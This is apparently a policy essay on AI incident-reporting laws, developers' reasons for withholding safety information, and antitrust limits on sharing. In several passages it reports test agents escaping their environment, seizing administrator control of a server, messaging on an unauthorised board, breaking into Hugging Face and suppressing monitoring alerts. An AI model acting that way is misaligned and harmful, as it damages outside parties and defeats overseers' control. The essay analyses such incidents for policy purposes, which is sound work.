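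Only the deception clause can apply when no harm has occurred, and each of its conditions is open to argument. In the hypothetical case, the agent disguised a file, which is clearly deceptive. The agents in July got around controls and exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, but an agent can break through a control without misleading anyone. OpenAI could tell from its logs whether its agents hid or disguised what they were doing.

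The clause also excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, was meant to make models attack test targets, not deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that a test that rewards models for breaking into systems is bound to encourage them to break out of systems too. Finally, the law gives no measure for a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and if it decides the risk has not materially increased, it files nothing for anyone to review.

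In the EU, whether an incident must be reported depends first on which model was involved. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Lau and colleagues, the attack involved two OpenAI models, only one of which was the research prototype. If the other was already available to customers in the EU, the reporting duty could apply to its part in the attack. The exclusion leaves a large gap, because developers use their most capable models internally before they sell them.

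The EU code is also unclear about when companies must report cyberattacks. It gives them five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach", and it counts access to a model's weights as exfiltration even if the weights aren't transferred. The near miss would seem to qualify as soon as the agent opened the file. But the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, and cyberattacks are not among the four results the Act lists. On a strict reading, a company must report a breach only if the breach led to one of those results.

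The Hugging Face intrusion could count as a serious incident if the agents took personal data about people in Europe, because that might have infringed EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. It could also count if stolen credentials and the cost of repairs amount to serious harm to property. The law firm Latham & Watkins observes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 explains the reporting duty only for high-risk systems.

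### When the deadline starts

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. If the event was reportable, OpenAI had to report it by July 25 under the EU code and by August 4 in California. New York's deadline would have been July 23 if its law had been in force. OpenAI published its first account on July 21, before all three dates, so none of the deadlines would have been hard to meet once the company understood what had happened.

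It is harder to tell whether and when the earlier warning signs started the reporting deadline. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that takeover met the deception clause, California's 15-day deadline fell on July 20, the same day OpenAI learned about Hugging Face. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not understand in time what was happening. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident its leaders haven't understood.

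That argument is harder to make in New York. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours also start when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A court could decide that the responders' knowledge was enough to start the 72 hours. Large developers will have a reason to make sure that staff who see something alarming tell the people responsible for reporting it. Faster internal reporting could improve safety more than the shorter deadline itself, since it also lets a company stop a test sooner.

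### What happens after a developer files a report

A developer can already report an incident in California through a secure portal, also open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. On the form, the filer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Cal OES must review every developer's report. It or the state attorney general may then send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

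Other developers are not on that list, and they cannot get the report through a public records request because the law exempts it. The exemption also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI reported the July break-in.

Other companies are most likely to learn about an incident from an annual summary. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listing showed no such report in August 2026. An incident from January 2026 could therefore take almost a year to appear, whereas news of Irregular's faulty test reached several developers within days.

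The first summary may also contain little that developers can use. Suppose Cal OES reviews two incidents in a year, one of which has been in the newspapers. A description detailed enough for other companies to learn from would identify the developers, but engineers would learn nothing from a count of incidents. The law also forbids Cal OES to publish anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and publishing how an agent escaped a test environment could compromise both.

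New York's first summary is due in January 2028. It may include any information that the new office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with recommended changes to the law. The office could describe a common fault without linking it to an incident, for example by warning that test environments need a separate check of their internet connection. Nothing else in either state law comes as close to sending lessons back to developers, but the office doesn't have to include such information, and the summary goes to politicians.

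Reports under the EU code contain much more. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after that. Reports also include the company's recommendations to the authorities, so it could ask the AI Office to warn other developers. The code's section on incidents does not require the office to pass on the lessons, and there is no public example of it doing so.

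None of the three laws has yet produced a public lesson for other developers. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that other developers, as well as governments, receive descriptions of incidents, including near misses. California and New York adopted only the reporting to governments and mostly left out near misses.

### What public databases can supply

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are open to anyone and draw largely on press reports, which the OECD's monitor collects automatically. They are useful for finding well-documented cases, seeing which kinds of product attract complaints, checking what a company said at the time, and comparing how companies explained similar failures. The EU code also directs signatories to search incident databases and news reports for serious incidents.

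The databases cannot show how often incidents happen inside AI companies. By July 1, 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all entered outside systems, but none of the companies had disclosed it, so a database built from press reports could not yet have listed any of these events as AI incidents. By the end of September it could have listed them all, and a chart by publication date would have shown a sudden rise in break-ins, even though they had begun in April.

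Press coverage also introduces errors. An article that wrongly blamed Irregular for all the incidents known in August could lead a database to merge separate events. Several articles about the same event could lead it to count that event more than once if nobody noticed the overlap. Careful editors can fix such mistakes, but they can't add the logs, root causes or near misses that a company has never published. Those details are the most useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a competitor's failure could happen in their own test environment.

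### Reporting bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged the break-in. The bill would create a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Axios coverage cited by Lau and colleagues. A voluntary system can accept reports of near misses without anyone having to prove they meet a legal threshold. But it would depend on companies choosing to report their own failures, as the FMF's channel already does.

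The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). CAISI would also license independent auditors, and developers would have to report any potential hazard that an auditor found. Each violation would carry a $1 million penalty. In mid-June the sponsors were still collecting comments before formally introducing the bill.

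The draft's rule on auditors could cover problems that have not yet hurt anyone, and it would take away some of the developer's power to decide whether an event is worth reporting. Its effect would depend largely on what auditors are allowed to examine. Auditors who saw only policies and summaries would probably have missed the signs at OpenAI in May and June, which were in server logs and internal alerts.

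NetChoice, a technology industry group, fears the draft law would put developers' trade secrets at risk. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says the law would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. Concern about CAISI's capacity is fair, since its director left in July after three months in the job. The Tech Oversight Project opposes the draft's three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models.

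It isn't clear whether that ban would end incident reporting in California and New York. The Washington Examiner also reports that the draft would not override a new Illinois bill on transparency for the largest models, which seems to regulate much the same companies. The California and New York laws already allow a developer to comply by meeting a designated federal standard at least as strict as the state's, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Congress could therefore replace duplicate filing with a federal system without leaving the states uninformed.

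The House has also passed, by 216 votes to 212, a defence bill that would create an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme with protection for whistleblowers. The programme would apply within the Defense Department, so it would affect frontier developers only indirectly, if at all.

### Would broader duties discourage voluntary sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad reporting duties would produce too many reports and make companies more guarded with one another. It also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already finished its analysis.

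That last objection hardly applies to the existing laws. California and New York ask for a short description and allow amendments. The EU code leaves the root-cause analysis until later and lets a company note what it doesn't yet know.

Whether a reporting law would produce too many reports depends on what it covers. It would overwhelm a small office if it covered every strange output or blocked request, but probably not if it covered only cases in which an agent entered an outside system without permission. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 test runs, and Irregular's rate was below one in 10,000. At those rates, even a busy tester would file only a few reports a year. The number would rise if the law also covered failed attempts, but nobody has published enough data to estimate by how much.

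The Frontier Model Forum is right that companies apply vague definitions inconsistently, and the deception clause is a good example. But a definition can be both precise and broad. "The agent entered a system outside the authorised test" is easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in on the day OpenAI identified it.

The concern about guarded companies is more serious. Suppose Company A tells other FMF members that its agents have begun to evade monitoring. In New York, the message could later serve as evidence that A knew enough to start the 72-hour clock. If the event was plainly reportable, this does A no harm, because it had to file anyway. If the case was borderline, A's lawyers might advise it to say nothing until they had decided whether it must report. A company that receives the message has a similar problem,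 since it might search its own logs and find an incident it must report. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by barring regulators from using a warning to other developers as evidence of when a company knew about an incident. Protected reporting in aviation is one model for such a rule.

With voluntary channels, companies have little incentive to report their own failures. Google and Meta confirmed their models' break-ins only after journalists found out about them, and no public evidence shows that companies tell each other about near misses through the FMF.

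Current laws do little about this weakness because their definitions are so narrow. Most near misses fall outside mandatory reporting, as the FMF wants, so the 2026 incidents were a fair test of the voluntary approach. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI warned no other developer in May or June. A legal duty might have failed too, because the responsible managers had not understood the problem. But a duty with a penalty would at least have given the company a reason to find out what its own staff knew.

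In California, employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if their company would prefer to keep it quiet and no reportable incident has occurred. The company may not punish them for it. An engineer who had seen the messages in May could have made such a report if they believed the danger was that serious. Starting in 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information about these reports, so the public may learn whether employees report events that their companies did not.

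## Why do developers hold information back?

Apart from competition law, developers have at least seven reasons to keep safety information from one another. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026 that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Most of the other evidence for these reasons comes from current and former employees, or from officials who are suing a developer. Much of it concerns publishing information, which exposes a company far more than sharing it confidentially with five competitors does.

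### Commercial advantage

A developer that solves a safety problem first can gain a commercial advantage by keeping its method private. Business customers want reliable models, and a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, suggests that a company that expects stricter laws could also keep its methods private so that its competitors take longer to comply.

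The essay cites an April 2025 report in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models compare poorly with theirs. A senior Anthropic employee told the essay's author in 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. The author is confident that the companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why.

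For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors rather than a public good, and one called data "the new gold". They also worried that a dataset would reveal how a company had built its system. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. A self-driving company generally has to demonstrate safety before it can put its cars on the road, so safety knowledge is worth more to it than to an AI developer.

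Commercial advantage explains secrecy about methods better than secrecy about faults. A warning in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were getting out of their test environment would have given competitors little they could sell.

### Free riding

A company can read its competitors' warnings without sending any of its own, and so benefit from testing it didn't pay for. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats competition over safety as a collective-action problem, in which all the companies would gain from cooperating but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

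Nobody outside the FMF can tell whether any member free-rides, since the FMF doesn't publish who sends warnings. Gekker and colleagues recommend the remedies that other industries use, such as membership fees, expected contributions, and reporting requirements tied to the benefits of membership. But a contribution rule would need a quality test, or a company could meet it with trivial warnings.

### Reputation

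Publishing a fault invites bad press, especially if the company has no fix. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks, but conceded that other employees might feel more pressure than he did. The essay also suggests that a company might hide an effective safety method it considers too expensive, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

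Concern for reputation better explains why developers withhold information from the public than why they withhold it from each other, because a confidential channel removes most of the reputational risk. Between companies, reputation matters mainly if they expect leaks or don't want a competitor's sales staff to learn about the fault.

### Lawsuits and investigations

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later, it subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to subpoena third parties later, according to Axios reporting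 cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The report did not name the third parties, but an outside tester, or an industry body that kept its members' warnings, would be obvious candidates.

Eight states have also sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children. Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face break-in as well, and Arkansas wants a court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

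A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from California's November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI that publishing less is safer, because the case shows how prosecutors can use a company's disclosures against it. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", while Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He cited two more recent disclosures, in which OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*,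 2026).

But California also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

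The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, however. An order to change its testing or give up profits would hurt the company much more.

Private warnings can also end up in such cases. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The quotation does not identify the recipients, and some of the messages were probably notices to affected organisations, but a warning to another developer would be the same kind of document. The developer that received the warning could also hand it over voluntarily, since California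 Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invites anyone with information about similar incidents or risks to come forward.

These cases began after the July break-in, so they can't explain why OpenAI apparently warned nobody in May or June. They are more likely to affect what companies write down from now on. The federal government adds to the pressure. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's AI task force, said of agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

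### Dangerous details and customers' data

A warning about an attack may reveal how to carry it out, and every additional recipient could leak it. A shared collection is especially attractive to attackers because it holds details of several companies' unrepaired flaws. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the sharing system to have strong security, since a breach could leave the companies worse off than if they had never shared.

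There is little public evidence on how customer confidentiality affects sharing. Gekker and colleagues list contracts among the legal barriers to sharing, and report that government customers and companies in regulated industries increasingly want proof that an AI provider's staff can't see their data. If attackers took over a bank's account and used it to extract weapons information from a model, the developer could describe the attack to competitors without naming the bank. But the evidence would be in the bank's records, and the contract might forbid the developer from using them for that purpose.

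Irregular warned its customers in July 2026 despite confidentiality, but the warnings concerned a fault in its own test and didn't require it to reveal one customer's secrets to another.

### Staff time

Sharing a warning takes time because someone has to write it, remove confidential details and get approval from lawyers and managers. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff are generally free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the work it takes. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished and that the company should release more. The essay's author thinks most unpublished research is probably held back for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. Sandhaus and colleagues found that safety data took so much work to prepare that sharing it caused disputes even within a company.

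Recipients also spend time on the information they're sent, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum keeps its exchange narrow. But lack of time is a poor excuse for not sending a short warning, since OpenAI reported the flaw in JFrog's software within a day.

### A game with repeated rounds

A simple game with invented numbers shows how these drawbacks affect a company's choice. In each round, developers A and B each have one finding that would help the other. Sending it lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 5.

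| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

In a single round, A and B are each better off by 2 if they withhold, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although they could have had 3 each by sharing.

If the game may continue, the developers have a reason to cooperate. Let *p* be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose that each developer shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. If both keep sharing, each can expect

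3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

A developer that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5, so *p* must be at least 2/5.

Now suppose that lawyers fear each warning could turn up in a lawsuit, so the cost of sending one rises to 4. Each company then gains only 1 per round from mutual sharing, and the condition becomes 1/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5, so *p* must be at least 4/5. Sharing is still worthwhile for both companies, but only if they are much more confident that the exchange will last.

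Because *p* is the chance that the exchange will still be useful to both sides next time, it may fall short of 4/5 even for large developers that expect to compete for years. A company has less to lose by withholding now if it expects to pull far ahead or to leave the exchange on its lawyers' advice.

The game also assumes that both developers' findings are equally useful. If B's findings are worth only 1 to A, then A loses 1 in every round of mutual sharing, and no value of *p* makes sharing worthwhile for A. FAR.AI's results suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may have been in A's position on jailbreaks, with Google in B's. A company that is ahead might still share, because a disaster at a competitor could bring stricter rules for everyone, or because it needs help with a different problem.

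### When nobody notices the withholding

In the game, each developer sees at once whether the other has shared, but real companies don't. If A sends nothing for a month, B can't tell whether A found nothing or withheld what it found. If B never finds out, A can withhold in every round and collect 5 each time instead of 3. The threat to end cooperation then doesn't deter A, however likely another round is.

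Suppose instead that B has a chance *q* of noticing each time A withholds. By withholding, A saves 2 now but risks losing all the later rounds. Sharing holds only if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

*q* × *p* × 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2.

With a 90% chance of another round, *q*, the chance that withholding is detected, needs to be only about 7%. If legal exposure raises A's loss from sharing to 4, A avoids that loss by withholding and risks only 1 per later round, so *q* must be about 44%. Legal risk therefore makes an exchange depend much more on the companies' ability to detect withholding.

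If B treated every silence as a breach, the exchange would collapse the first time an honest company had nothing to report. B would do better to rely on evidence from outside the exchange, such as an independent tester's findings. In 2026 outsiders exposed some undisclosed incidents, including Google's, but slowly.

### Does sharing replace a company's own security work?

Economists studied a similar problem when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies that collect and distribute threat information. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) modelled companies that could each use what the others had learned. In the model, companies spend less on security when they share information, but their security can still improve because each benefits from the others' work. Without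 suitable incentives, however, each company tries to free-ride by using the others' information while withholding its own.

Suppose two developers each spend 10 on looking for jailbreaks and get 10 units of protection. They then start to share, and half of what each learns is useful to the other. If both cut their spending to 8, each has 8 + 4 = 12 units, so they are safer for less money. If both cut it to 6, each has 6 + 3 = 9 units and is less safe.

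Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a different result with a model in which companies also compete for customers. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when customers can easily switch between products. Strong competition is therefore not always a reason to expect companies to withhold information.

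Sharing information could plausibly reduce or increase the safety work other AI developers do, depending on what is shared. A collection of working jailbreaks can replace some of the recipient's own search. News of a new kind of failure can create work, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did for Anthropic. The FMF's members have not published figures for their safety spending before and after their 2025 agreement, so outsiders can't tell which effect has been larger.

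### How unclear terms and missing reports sustain each other

Unclear terms make a warning less useful. A recipient that doesn't know what the sender means by "critical" has to reproduce the finding to judge its urgency. If this extra work lowers a warning's value in the game from 5 to 3, mutual sharing gives each developer 1 instead of 3, and the chance of another round needed to sustain sharing rises from 2/5 to 2/3. If legal exposure also raises the sender's loss to 4, the sender loses more from each warning than the recipient gains, and the developers have no reason to exchange warnings.

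Unclear terms also make withholding harder to detect. A company can say that an event was not misalignment, or was too minor to count, and competitors can't show that it broke a promise without an agreed definition. The two figures in California's complaint, for example, could mean that OpenAI hid more than 50 serious incidents, or that it used a broader definition for investigators than for the public. An outsider can't tell which without the definition and a list of the events.

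The lack of reports, in turn, gives companies little reason to agree on terms. People can argue indefinitely about what "severe" means, but they have to decide how severe a real case is when they are faced with one. Work on the Jailbreak Rating Framework followed a disagreement over one flaw that Amazon found in an Anthropic model. If Amazon had kept the finding to itself, the companies would have had less reason to start that work.

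Progress on either problem should therefore help with the other, and companies don't need a complete taxonomy before they share anything. They could exchange short factual accounts of what happened, then agree on terms for the kinds of event that recur. The rapid warnings about Irregular's faulty test show that a plain description is sometimes enough.

### What would a safe harbor leave in place?

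A safe harbor is a legal provision that protects specified conduct from liability if certain conditions are met. A safe harbor for information sharing would address the legal risk of sending a warning, but most of the other obstacles would remain.

| Obstacle | Likely effect of a safe harbor |
|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | None |
| Free riding | None, unless companies had to contribute to get protection |
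| Reputation | Small, and only if the law also kept warnings confidential |
| Lawsuits and investigations | Could stop officials and plaintiffs from using the warning as evidence |
| Dangerous details | None |
| Customer confidentiality | None, unless the law overrode contracts |
| Staff time | Might save some legal review, but could add work to prove that a warning qualifies |

Even the protection from lawsuits would have limits. California is suing OpenAI over how it tested its models and what it told the public. A law that protected a warning to Anthropic would not excuse the testing or the public statements, and the state could still seek the underlying logs. This limit is sensible because a company could otherwise escape responsibility for an incident by telling a competitor about it.

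A safe harbor could still make a large difference. If it reduced what a company loses by sharing in the game from 4 to 2, the required chance of detection would fall from 44% to 7%. But each company would still gain by withholding in any single round, so someone would still have to check for withholding. The law would also need to define which warnings it protects, because vague terms would leave lawyers as cautious as before.

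### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reason to keep a working attack from the public while any company's model remains vulnerable, and they should never circulate victims' passwords. They can also justify a short delay while they confirm an alarming result, since false alarms would make people less likely to act on real ones. More speculatively, *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that models trained on published descriptions of AI misbehaviour might become more likely to misbehave, although the author doubts that this risk always outweighs the benefits of publishing.

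These are mainly reasons to limit who receives the information or how much detail it includes. If another developer needs the attack code to repair its own system, the sender can share the code with a few named engineers.

Developers can more easily justify keeping a finding completely secret from another developer when it would make the recipient's models more dangerous. For example, a training method might improve safety but also make models much more capable. Secrecy can also be right when the recipient can't keep the details safe, or when a government gave the company intelligence on condition that it not pass it on. Companies also stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits, but neither reduces the danger to another company with the same fault.

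## Does competition law stop developers from sharing safety information?

US competition law almost certainly allows one developer to warn another about a jailbreak, but it may well forbid them from agreeing to delay their next models. Public debate in 2026 often treated these as one question, which made the law look like a bigger obstacle to sharing information than it is. Still, company lawyers have to give advice before any court has ruled, and their caution can also prevent lawful contact.

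### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints that two or more parties have agreed on. A developer that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, even if the decision harms its customers.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", such as agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. In these cases, a court does not ask whether the agreement did harm or whether the companies meant well. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by slowing innovation. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps because it led to a product that none of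 them could have built alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Public safety is hard to include in this comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to weigh the argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers who defended an agreement by arguing that the AI race is dangerous would have the same problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised Congress on the exemption bill described below, also warns that safety justifications do poorly under the rule of reason.

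Exchanges of information between competitors normally fall under the rule of reason. They become unlawful when they help competitors coordinate prices, output or other decisions they should make independently. The risk is greatest when a few companies dominate the market and the information is recent, detailed and private. Frontier AI has few leading companies, which raises the risk, but the subject of the exchange matters more. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which share enforcement of competition law, issued a statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement favoured sharing technical data, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, as opposed to prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. A jailbreak report is clearly technical data of this kind.

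The EU has a similar prohibition in Article 101 of its treaty, with an exception for agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. The European Commission's rules on joint research, as Felstead quotes them, say cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Two developers that test each other's models with different methods would fit that description. But the Commission has also punished companies that cooperated on technology. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, it fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

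### What changed when the agencies withdrew their guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult the agencies' Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which explained how officials weighed a joint project's benefits against its harm. The guidelines included a safety zone. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20% of each affected market.

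The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They said the text no longer reflected the case law and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Sherman Act, and it probably removed little formal protection for the largest developers, because the FMF's six members almost certainly exceed the safety zone's 20% limit in any market for frontier models. Small developers lost more, since some might have qualified for the safety zone. The large companies' lawyers mainly lost an official method of analysis they could cite when they approved a project. The agencies now decide case by case, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026).

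On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the withdrawal, said in the Justice Department announcement that it had "left millions of businesses in the dark". RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and others used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI security. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering an update, but the agencies had apparently not issued one by November 17. On that day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked experts whether AI companies that slow down together for safety need special protection or existing principles are enough.

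Companies have other ways to get reassurance, but most are slow. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department would challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects registered research ventures from being treated as automatically illegal and from triple damages, but it suits formal projects better than a quick call between engineers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection as only partial.

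A review that takes months is too slow for a single urgent jailbreak, but it could work for a permanent channel, because the FMF would need to ask only once whether its three categories of information and nine permitted uses are acceptable. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

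### Four cases, from a warning to a joint delay

The grades below are estimates of the risk under US law, since the courts have not yet settled how it applies to AI developers.

| Case | Risk | Main reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A tells Company B about a jailbreak | Very low | The information is technical and helps B protect its users | A adds its launch plans or prices |
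| A and B exchange results of dangerous-capability tests | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | The results help with safety but can reveal the next product | Staff who set prices or launch dates see them |
| A and B agree on a common threshold for release | Moderate | It resembles an industry safety standard but limits what each may sell | The threshold shuts out competitors, or the companies agree not to exceed it |
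| A and B agree to delay their models | High | A court could treat the delay as a limit on output | The delay has no end date and no specific flaw to fix |

The second case depends on what the recipient can infer. Suppose A and B send each other monthly cyber-test scores for models they have not released. If B learns that A's next model is far behind, B can safely postpone its launch or charge more, and customers lose the benefit of competition even though the companies never agreed to do either. The companies could reduce this risk by sending the results only to safety staff, or by letting an outside body compare them and report only the dangers. The FMF's limits on how shared information can be used serve the same purpose.

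An agreement on a common threshold is more likely to be lawful than an agreement to delay. If the companies agree not to release a model that could help with biological weapons until it has certain safeguards, each remains free to build the safeguards faster and launch first. But developers would risk breaking competition law if they also agreed, as the European carmakers did, that nobody should do better than the minimum. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department antitrust official, told Clubic that a joint decision not to adopt safety measures could expose developers to the charge of conspiring not to improve their products. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan would have to account for this risk in its rules.

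An agreement to delay releasing models could count as a limit on output, which courts may condemn outright. Just Security describes two situations in which such an agreement might still help the public. Several companies might want to give the US government more than the 30 days of pre-release access that a recent executive order requests, but each might fear falling behind if it did so alone. Or several might want to restrict comparable new models to trusted customers for a time so that Chinese developers cannot copy them, but this would achieve little if even one company released its model widely.

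Lawyers disagree about how courts would treat such plans. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and qualify as ancillary restraints, which courts tolerate because a legitimate joint project needs them. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the developers have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He told Clubic that competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output, and that the companies could have stressed joint safety protocols and presented later releases as a side effect.

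Bergmayer's point affects the legal argument as well as public relations. If A and B find the same flaw and hold back both models for three weeks while they test a joint repair, the delay clearly serves a project. A general promise to develop more slowly serves no such project, so Lawrence's argument would be harder to apply.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. He suggested that the government mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or a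 new law before starting work. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks without an exemption.

OpenAI could be right that it needs no waiver for what it is doing, and Amodei could be right that his proposal needs one. Lehane was talking about current safety discussions, which appeared to concern cooperation rather than an agreement to slow down, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Asianet Newsable. Amodei wanted the companies to discuss their pace as well. The request also seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

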